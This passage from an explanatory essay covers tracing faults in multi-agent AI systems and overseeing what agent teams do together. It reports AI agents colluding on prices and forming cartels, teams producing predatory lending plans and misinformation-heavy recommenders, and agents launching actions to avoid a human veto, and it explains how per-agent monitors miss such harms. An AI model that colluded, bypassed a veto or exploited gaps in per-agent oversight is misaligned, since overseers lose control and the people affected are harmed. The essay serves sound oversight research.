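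The fault can also lie in the middle of a chain. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which one agent retrieved a table of film rankings, a second compared two rankings, and the system answered that they shared five films when they shared six. The retrieved table included the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, so the second agent was at fault. Without the table, nobody could have told whether the first agent had failed to find the film or the second had overlooked it.

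### Several answers, or none

The same failure can sometimes reasonably be blamed on different agents. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent had the job of catching a mistake and missed it, they blame the later agent. In the bus report, the editor checks only the prose, so the researcher is still responsible. If the council had given the editor web access and told it to check every price, the editor would be responsible instead, even though the researcher had made the same mistake.

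Other failures have no decisive step, because no single correction would have prevented them. Suppose the analyst had also entered the running costs as £50,000 instead of £120,000. Correcting the researcher's price would give a total of £495,000, and correcting the running costs would give £470,000. Either way, electric buses would still look cheaper than diesel. In such cases, *DCFA* (2026) chooses the correction that reduces the failure most, which here is the correction to the researcher's price.

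Systems recover from many mistakes, so finding the first one doesn't necessarily show which agent caused the failure. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2% of the 500 successful debates they examined.

Experts who read the same trace often disagree about which step was at fault. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In et al., 2026), three experts marked every step they considered at fault in 289 failed runs, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst who expected the agents to start with a web search blamed a different step from one who thought starting with code was acceptable. A model that names a reasonable step can therefore be marked wrong if the dataset accepts only one answer. The match was much better when the researchers sampled several answers from a model and compared them with all the experts' views. Some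 improvement was to be expected, because several guesses are more likely than one to match at least one expert.

### The first measurements

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The tasks require web research and other tool use. A program assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, and people designed the team for the other 58.

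The researchers tried three ways of using a language model as the judge. It read the whole trace at once, went through it step by step until it found a decisive mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining trace contained the mistake. Reading everything at once was best for naming the agent, averaging 53.5% accuracy. Going step by step was best for naming the step, but it averaged only 14.2%. The hand-designed team's runs were especially difficult and about three times as long as those of the automatically assembled teams. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports step accuracies of 25.5% for the automatically assembled teams and 8.8% for the hand-designed one.

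*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in a run, so a judge can pick the wrong action and still name the right agent. This is partly why naming the agent is easier than finding the action that caused the failure. In a pipeline like the bus report, where each agent acts once, the two tasks are the same.

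The judges also had incomplete evidence, because Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its cases. They collected 220 new failures with full records and varied how much information they gave a judge. With only the agents' outputs, the judge identified the right step 17% of the time and the right agent 54% of the time. Adding each agent's inputs and a description of the system raised these figures to 30% and 66%. This is the best evidence that better records at handoffs help, although the study recorded complete inputs and did not test source notes like those in the bus example.

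Early mistakes were still hard to find. In Magentic-One, one of Chen and colleagues' systems, an orchestrator directs a fixed group of specialists. When the decisive step came in the last third of a Magentic-One run, the judge located it 52% of the time, compared with only 8% when it came in the first third. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until much later, as with the researcher's price.

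### How far 2026 has moved the results

The best methods of 2026 reconstruct how information moved between steps. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), one model maps which earlier outputs each later step reused. A second model starts from a suspicious step and works backwards, as the council officer did. It moves the blame to an earlier step only if the error already appears there in the log. Deng and colleagues use a similar map of dependencies, and have a model judge whether correcting each suspected step would have made the run succeed.

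| Method | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best method for each measure | Who&When, average | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, automatic teams | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, hand-designed team | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 85.4% | 80.3% |

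On the original dataset, the best systems now find the exact step about half the time and the right agent about 70% of the time. Much of Bakish and colleagues' result comes from a stronger model. Claude Opus 5 found the exact step in 46.4% of the automatic teams' runs by reading only the raw log, and the full method added nine percentage points. With two weaker models, grouping consecutive steps by the same agent raised accuracy from about 20% to between 45% and 48%. Clear boundaries between agents seem to make a trace easier for a model to read.

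Some of the progress may come from counting steps more accurately rather than from better diagnosis. With the model GLM-5.2, Deng and colleagues' method named the exact step in 52.7% of runs, compared with 17.9% when the same model read the whole trace at once. The gap was smaller when answers within one step counted as correct (57.1% against 46.7%), and smaller still within three steps (71.7% against 68.5%). An engineer who looks at the surrounding steps anyway would gain much less than the exact-step figures suggest.

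The 80.3% in the last row needs more caution. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset keeps a run only if the inserted error turns success into failure. This makes it much more certain which step was decisive, but an inserted error may not resemble one an agent makes by itself.

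In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step without seeing the others. It picked the faulty step in 95% and 100% of runs from the two systems in Who&When Pro that record agents' reasoning. This method could not find the researcher's missing battery, because the note "£348,500" looks fine until someone compares it with the page. Xu and Gao could not tell whether the inserted mistakes were obvious or carried traces of how they had been inserted.

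A model trained on such data can learn to rely on the wrong cue. In one of the systems, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped right after the inserted error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when they added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Untrained models lost at most nine points. On a different dataset, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each located 54.5% of 55 naturally occurring failures. That is close to the best results on Who&When, and probably a better guide to ordinary debugging than the 80% figure.

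### One agent with one long trace

If a single agent had written the bus report, its trace would contain the manufacturer's page, the footnote and every later use of the price, in order. Nobody would have to match records from four agents or work out what each had seen. Identifying the responsible agent would be trivial, but it wouldn't narrow down where in the trace to look for the error.

Finding the decisive step in a failure seems to be about as hard with a single agent as with a team. Chen and colleagues' judge found it in 29.6% of failures by SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software, and in 30.6% and 30.8% of failures by the two multi-agent systems. The SWE-Agent result comes from only 44 failures, and its tasks were different, so the comparison could have missed a moderate advantage for either design.

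The evidence that faults are easier to find in single-agent runs is mixed. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves these runs out of its tests on Who&When Pro because models already find nearly all the faults in them. But the two systems on which Xu and Gao's classifier did so well are also single-agent systems, and on one of them GPT-4.1 found only 58.8% of the faults without special training.

The length of the record is a bigger problem. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 failed runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Their median length was 286,000 tokens, compared with 2,400 for the automatic teams in Who&When. Claude Opus 4.8 had to identify the kind of mistake that first sent each run wrong, and scored 0.471 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Asking the model to reconsider raised the score only to 0.479, but telling it to look for evidence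 it had not yet read raised the score to 0.608. On the short Who&When traces, the same instruction often led models to abandon correct answers, because there was little left to read.

People also find it harder to locate failures in long traces. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators marked the critical step in customer service runs averaging 29 steps and software runs averaging 120. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.91 for the shorter runs and 0.67 for the longer ones. Dividing work into narrow roles can help if the handoffs let an engineer rule out whole agents without reading their traces. The bus officer could skip everything the writer did once she saw that its text matched the table.

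### Whether finding the fault saves work

Once the officer has found the missing battery, she can correct one line of the notes and rerun only the last three agents. A single agent can also restart partway through if a program has saved its state. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which studies how agents manage their context, tests suspected causes this way. It keeps the run fixed up to the suspect step and changes only the agent's input at that step, because a full rerun costs more and may diverge for unrelated reasons. In Chen and colleagues' tests, letting the judge rerun parts of a failed task raised its accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 30.3% to 33.3%.

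At present accuracy, restarting from the suspected step may save little computation. Suppose a run has n steps of equal cost, the fault is equally likely to be in any of them, and a judge names the right step with probability a. If its guesses are also spread evenly, restarting from the suspected step costs (n + 1)/2 steps on average. If a wrong guess always means rerunning the whole task as well, the expected cost is

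(n + 1)/2 + (1 − a)n.

This is less than n only if a is greater than (n + 1)/(2n), which is 52.5% for a run of 20 steps. Deng and colleagues' 52.7% is barely above that, before counting the computation the diagnosis takes. The formula somewhat overestimates the number of steps, because restarting too early still repeats the faulty step. Restarting three steps before the suspected step therefore allows for some error in the diagnosis. With their 71.7% accuracy within three steps, and restarting from the beginning when the suspected step is one of the first four, the expected number of steps is about 18.9 instead of 20.

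Finding the cause is more useful when the agent would repeat its mistake. If the whole bus report were rerun, the researcher would probably miss the footnote again, since it would have the same instructions and the same page. Someone who knows the cause can tell the researcher to include the battery.

Yu and colleagues tested a repair of this kind by using REPA, their model of how errors spread, to choose which agent should receive extra evidence from a search. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points, and the teams used 16% more tokens, far fewer than doing all the work twice would take. The baseline was the same teams without any search, so the gain reflects both the extra evidence and the choice of which agent received it.

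Diagnoses can also improve later runs. Deng and colleagues added theirs to a system that turns lessons from past traces into reusable instructions, and accuracy on new tasks rose by 6 to 15 points compared with the system's own method of drawing lessons. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, 2026) trained a small model to attribute failures and reports gains of 4.8% to 14.2% when existing multi-agent systems used its feedback. A diagnosis that is right only half the time can still be useful this way, because one corrected instruction helps on every later task.

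## Whether anyone sees what the whole system does

Tracing a fault starts when somebody notices a bad result. A council officer can spot the error in the bus report because the wrong conclusion is on the page. Other bad results consist of what several agents do together and don't appear in any one agent's work. If each agent has its own overseer, every overseer may see acceptable behaviour while the agents' combined behaviour is unacceptable.

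Even if overseers make every agent follow a rule, the system as a whole can still break it, depending on the rule. If no agent pays an unapproved supplier, the system doesn't either. But if the rule is to spend no more than £30,000, two agents that each spend £20,000 both follow it, while the system spends £40,000 and breaks it.

### Five agents and one budget

Suppose a company has five purchasing agents. Each may spend up to £10,000 a month, and the company's limit for all five is £30,000. One month, each agent spends £7,000. Each passes the check on its own spending, but the total is £35,000. Even an overseer who watched four of the agents would see only £28,000, which is within the company's limit.

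To notice the overspending, an overseer needs to know the company's limit, which agents count towards it, and how much each has committed so far, including orders placed but not yet paid for. Without those unpaid orders, it would notice only when the invoices arrive. The overseer doesn't need the agents' messages or their reasons for buying. To prevent the overspending, it must also get the running total before the fifth order goes out and be able to refuse that order.

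The company could instead lower each agent's limit to £6,000. The five separate checks would then guarantee that total spending stayed within the overall limit, but no agent could use what another left unspent, as with the commands divided in advance in Heng's test.

Money is an easy case because anyone can add up the amounts. A rule that a lender must not exploit poor customers has no such total to check, so somebody has to judge the plan as a whole. If nobody does, people who intend harm can take advantage, because, as Anderson points out, monitors that check agents one at a time can miss a harmful task divided among several of them.

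### Teams that behave worse than one agent

Researchers can test whether a model's good conduct carries over to a team by giving the same task to a single agent and to a team of agents running the same model. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on 12 tasks in which worse conduct could bring better business results.

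In ten of the tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers modelled these tasks on cases that US federal agencies had pursued, such as discriminatory lending and cheating on emissions tests. Agents acting as managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and one of them wrote the final proposal. In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a programming job among coding agents. One program had to recommend news articles, and false stories drew more views. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

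Seven language models scored each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics scale came from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. Most of the lead researchers work at Anthropic. For the programs, the researchers measured the share of false articles recommended and the share of sepsis cases missed.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals did better on business goals on average than those of a single agent, but scored 2.92 points lower on ethics. Some of this gap came from single agents refusing the job more often, since a refusal earned nearly full marks for ethics. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams also judged the teams' work less ethical. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. However, only one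 person rated each proposal, so agreement between raters is unknown.

In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from its most profitable borrowers, who often extended their loans or paid late fees. Many of them were poor or from minority communities. A single agent refused to target vulnerable people and proposed fairer loans and financial education. A team of agents proposed finding customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000 and selling them products that would keep them borrowing longer. Some agents on the team had raised ethical concerns, which led to a section on keeping records that would help the bank defend itself to regulators.

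In one of the news programs, an agent wrote in the documentation that the program was meant to minimise misinformation, while another agent wrote code that put the articles most likely to be false at the top. False articles made up 88% of the program's recommendations, compared with 20% for a program written by a single agent. Shen and colleagues attribute this to neither agent being able to see the other's work. But the coding agents shared one codebase, so either could probably have opened the other's file. The more likely problem is that nobody was assigned to compare the two.

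Shen and colleagues give two explanations for the gap, based on reading the transcripts. The first is that dividing the task narrowed what each agent thought about. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, mostly did not. The second is that agents failed to correct one another. In the consultancy, they ignored colleagues who objected and then stopped emailing them. In one programming run, an agent approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation, although it had written a more balanced method itself. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them, for example by giving narrow agents the whole brief. They mention experiments in which extra review failed to close the gap, but don't report the results.

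If work can be routed around an agent that refuses, a team is more likely than a single agent to carry out a bad request. Suppose each agent has a 60% chance of refusing. A single agent then goes ahead 40% of the time, while in a team of five that decide independently, at least one goes ahead 92% of the time. The real difference is smaller because copies of one model tend to decide alike, an unusual case in which correlated behaviour makes a team safer.

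The gap also depends on the model. The table shows how far the teams' ethics scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell below those of single agents.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

With the newer model, Opus 4.5, the gap between single agents and teams almost disappeared on two of the three kinds of task. On the third, news recommendations, both improved equally, so the gap stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4 also had a large gap, but the two OpenAI models had no consistent one. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini's teams often failed because agents sent emails in the wrong format. Good conduct therefore doesn't automatically carry over from a single agent to a team, but better training can sometimes make it do so. Reorganising the team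 seems less promising, since structure made little difference in 90 randomly generated consultancies of 3 to 16 agents.

All of this misconduct was visible to someone who examined the finished work. The human raters recognised the bad proposals by reading them, and running the news program on new articles revealed its recommendations. Dividing the work hid the problem from the agents on the team, and would also have hidden it from an overseer who read only the program's documentation or one agent's trace.

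### Agents that would each accept a veto

Noticing bad behaviour is of little use if people can't stop the agents. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that agents that are individually corrigible may not be corrigible as a group.

They start from an older model with one agent and one person. The agent can act, ask the person first, or switch itself off. The person knows how valuable the action would be, but the agent has only an estimate, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The person sometimes chooses wrongly, and does so more often when a number called β is larger. If the agent's estimate follows a normal distribution, asking is at least as good as the alternatives when

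|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

An unsure agent asks the person because the person knows more. An agent that is confident, or expects the person to make many mistakes, goes ahead or gives up without asking.

Suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, and one manager can veto either campaign. With σ and β both equal to 1, an agent on its own asks when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, so each would ask if it were alone. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the firm earns 40% of what the first would earn alone plus 60% of what the second would. The table gives the value the first agent expects from each of its choices.

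| First agent's choice | Second launches | Second asks | Second scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Ask | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Scrap | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

The first agent does best to ask if the second scraps its own campaign, and to launch otherwise. If the first launches, the second does best to launch too. Both launching without asking is the only outcome in which neither agent could do better by changing its own choice. By launching without asking, the first agent prevents the manager from vetoing its campaign and running only the second agent's, which the first expects to lose money.

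The shared budget causes the problem. If the firm earned the sum of what the two campaigns would earn separately, each agent would add the same amount whatever the other did, and would ask just as it does alone. Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigibility then carries over to any number of agents. In general, an agent's choice depends on how much its action adds to what the other agent does. In the example, the first agent expects its campaign to add 0.384 to the second. That estimate has a variance of 0.32, so the limit for asking falls from 0.5 to 0.16, and the agent launches.

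Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because small departures from it can break the result. That is true for agents near the limit, like these two, but agents further from the limit can tolerate larger departures. If running both campaigns added a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent that expected its own campaign to earn 0.40 would stop asking, but one that expected 0.10 would still ask.

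The example assumes that the agents choose at the same moment, cannot communicate, know each other's beliefs and never revise their own. It also assumes that the manager can make mistakes, because asking a manager who always chose correctly would never be worse than launching. The result is a theorem about ideal decision-makers, and Agrawal and colleagues did not test language models.

Communication would solve some versions of the problem. In an example from an earlier version of Agrawal and colleagues' paper, two countries' AI systems respond to a threat to undersea cables. Each system gets 6 if both wait for human approval, and 3 if both act at once. Acting is better than waiting only if the other system acts too, so a believable promise to wait from one system would give the other reason to wait. Such a promise would fail in the advertising example, because the first agent prefers to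 launch even when the second asks.

Limiting the agents' permissions is more dependable. The agents in the model can override the manager's veto. If only the manager could release the money, neither agent could launch a campaign alone, whatever it preferred, but the manager would have to decide on every campaign.

### Prices that match without messages

Agents may also coordinate without leaving an overseer anything suspicious to read. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a pricing game in which three to eight agents acted as competing sellers. Each paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

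Anthropic describes both results as collusion. The evidence is much stronger for the first, because the second is a pattern of matching prices, which can also result from competition. If sellers offer the same product and customers buy the cheapest, competition pushes every price towards the wholesale price. Anthropic doesn't give the price levels in the runs without messages, so it is unclear how much customers were overcharged, if at all. An overseer would need the sellers' costs as well as their prices to tell collusion from competition.

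However, sellers that can see each other's prices can keep them high without any agreement. Suppose three sellers charge 14 for something that costs them 10, and share 100 customers equally. Each earns about 133 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 13.99 gets all the customers and earns 399. If the others respond by selling at cost, it earns nothing in later rounds, and two such rounds wipe out the gain. A seller that expects this response will keep its price at 14. Someone who watched only that seller would see it check public prices and set its own, as many shops do.

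These agents represented rival firms, so in a real market each firm would probably have only its own agent's trace. A company that divides its own work among agents can collect all their traces, which makes this kind of coordination easier to investigate.

Agents can also make the same choice at the same time because they reason alike. Anthropic had agents play a repeated game in which they could talk and did better if they cooperated, but each was tempted to cheat. They all adopted the same strategy and cheated at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards. Whether agents collude may depend heavily on their training. Anderson describes a test in which Claude models ran competing vending machine businesses and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to help the models resist hostile agents. When it removed that training and some business training from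 Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

### When narrow agents add up to one agent

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a broader theory of goals and abilities that belong to a group but to none of its members. An ability can arise when one part supplies what another lacks. In one common kind of machine learning, for example, one component chooses actions without looking ahead and another only judges how good a situation is, but together they can learn to plan for the long term.

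A group's goals are harder to define. Hammond and colleagues say that a group has a goal if assuming so helps predict what it does. The goal of building a mound predicts a termite colony's behaviour well, even though no single termite need have that goal. They also imagine a social network whose moderation programs are each designed to increase engagement or remove unpopular posts, but together shift users' political views. An overseer who examined any one program would see only that it was working as designed.

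They describe these ideas as speculative, and in February 2025 they knew of no case of collective agency among language-model agents. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came closer to one, but many of the agents seem to have been trying to cheat before they met, so it is weak evidence that a group can have a goal that none of its members had.

Hammond and colleagues' theory is also an objection to Drexler's proposal to replace one general agent with many bounded services. The services may be safe partly because each has a narrow subject, a short memory or no long-term plans, and combining them can remove those limits. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019) argues that powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a single agent. Whatever combines the services needs a broad understanding of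 the task, and if it also has a long-term goal, it can use the services to pursue that goal.

A defender of Drexler could reply that bounded services could also do the combining, and that developers could record which services each job uses. In Ngo's summary, Drexler wanted safety researchers to study which combinations of services, tasks and selection pressures could lead to risky behaviour, so he did not assume that safe services would make a safe system.

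The objection applies most clearly to systems with an orchestrator. If an orchestrator plans the whole job, reads every result and can call on every worker, the system can behave much like a single agent with tools, even if each worker is narrow. No agent in a fixed pipeline has that much control, but the agents can still produce a bad result together.

### What one overseer can read

Dividing work also helps overseers, because narrow tasks are easier to specify and judge, and a company can log and read the messages between agents. The company can also give the traces of all its agents to one overseer, who can then see every part of the work.

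An overseer who judges a narrow task by its description will miss whatever the description leaves out. Shen and colleagues found that agents tended to drop a constraint unless their part of the task included it. Repeating the constraint in every description might therefore improve the agents' behaviour, though the study did not test this. Repeating it would not solve the budget problem, because a purchasing agent given the £30,000 limit would still need information about what the other four had spent.

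The emails in the simulated consultancy recorded agents raising objections and colleagues then leaving them out, a pattern an overseer could look for. In the pricing game without private messages, an overseer would have had only the list of prices. Anderson expects that training agents to cooperate within tight length limits will reward efficient messages that are harder for people to interpret, but he gives no measurements.

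Giving one overseer the whole record is the strongest answer, but a person could need months to read it. Anthropic's 45 agents used 27 million tokens in their search for software flaws, or about 20 million words at three-quarters of a word per token. A person reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need about 34 weeks. A model could read everything once for $81, assuming a price of $3 per million tokens.

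Reading the whole record once may not be enough. A model that can take in a million tokens at once would have to read it in 27 parts and carry the important facts from one part to the next, and it could lose some of them, as agents do when they hand over work. Claude Opus 4.8 struggled even with Raj and colleagues' single traces, which were typically about half as long as the average record for one of the 45 agents.

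Searching for conflicts between agents takes even more reading. Comparing every pair of the 45 records would take 990 comparisons and about 1.2 billion tokens, and cost about $3,600, even if a model could read two whole records at once. Some conflicts, like the one between the three bus planners, appear only when someone considers three agents together. Comparing every group of three would take about 26 billion tokens and cost about $77,000. A single agent doing as much work might leave an equally long record, but there would be no separate agents to compare.

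An overseer that knows what to look for can avoid most of this reading. In the purchasing example, it needs only the five amounts and the limit. Shen and colleagues measured the share of false articles without reading any agent's trace. But somebody has to think of the measure first and test the agents together. Anderson found very few tests of groups of agents in the safety reports that AI developers publish with new models. Apart from some basic tests for Claude Opus 5, the only such test he found was the vending machine competition.
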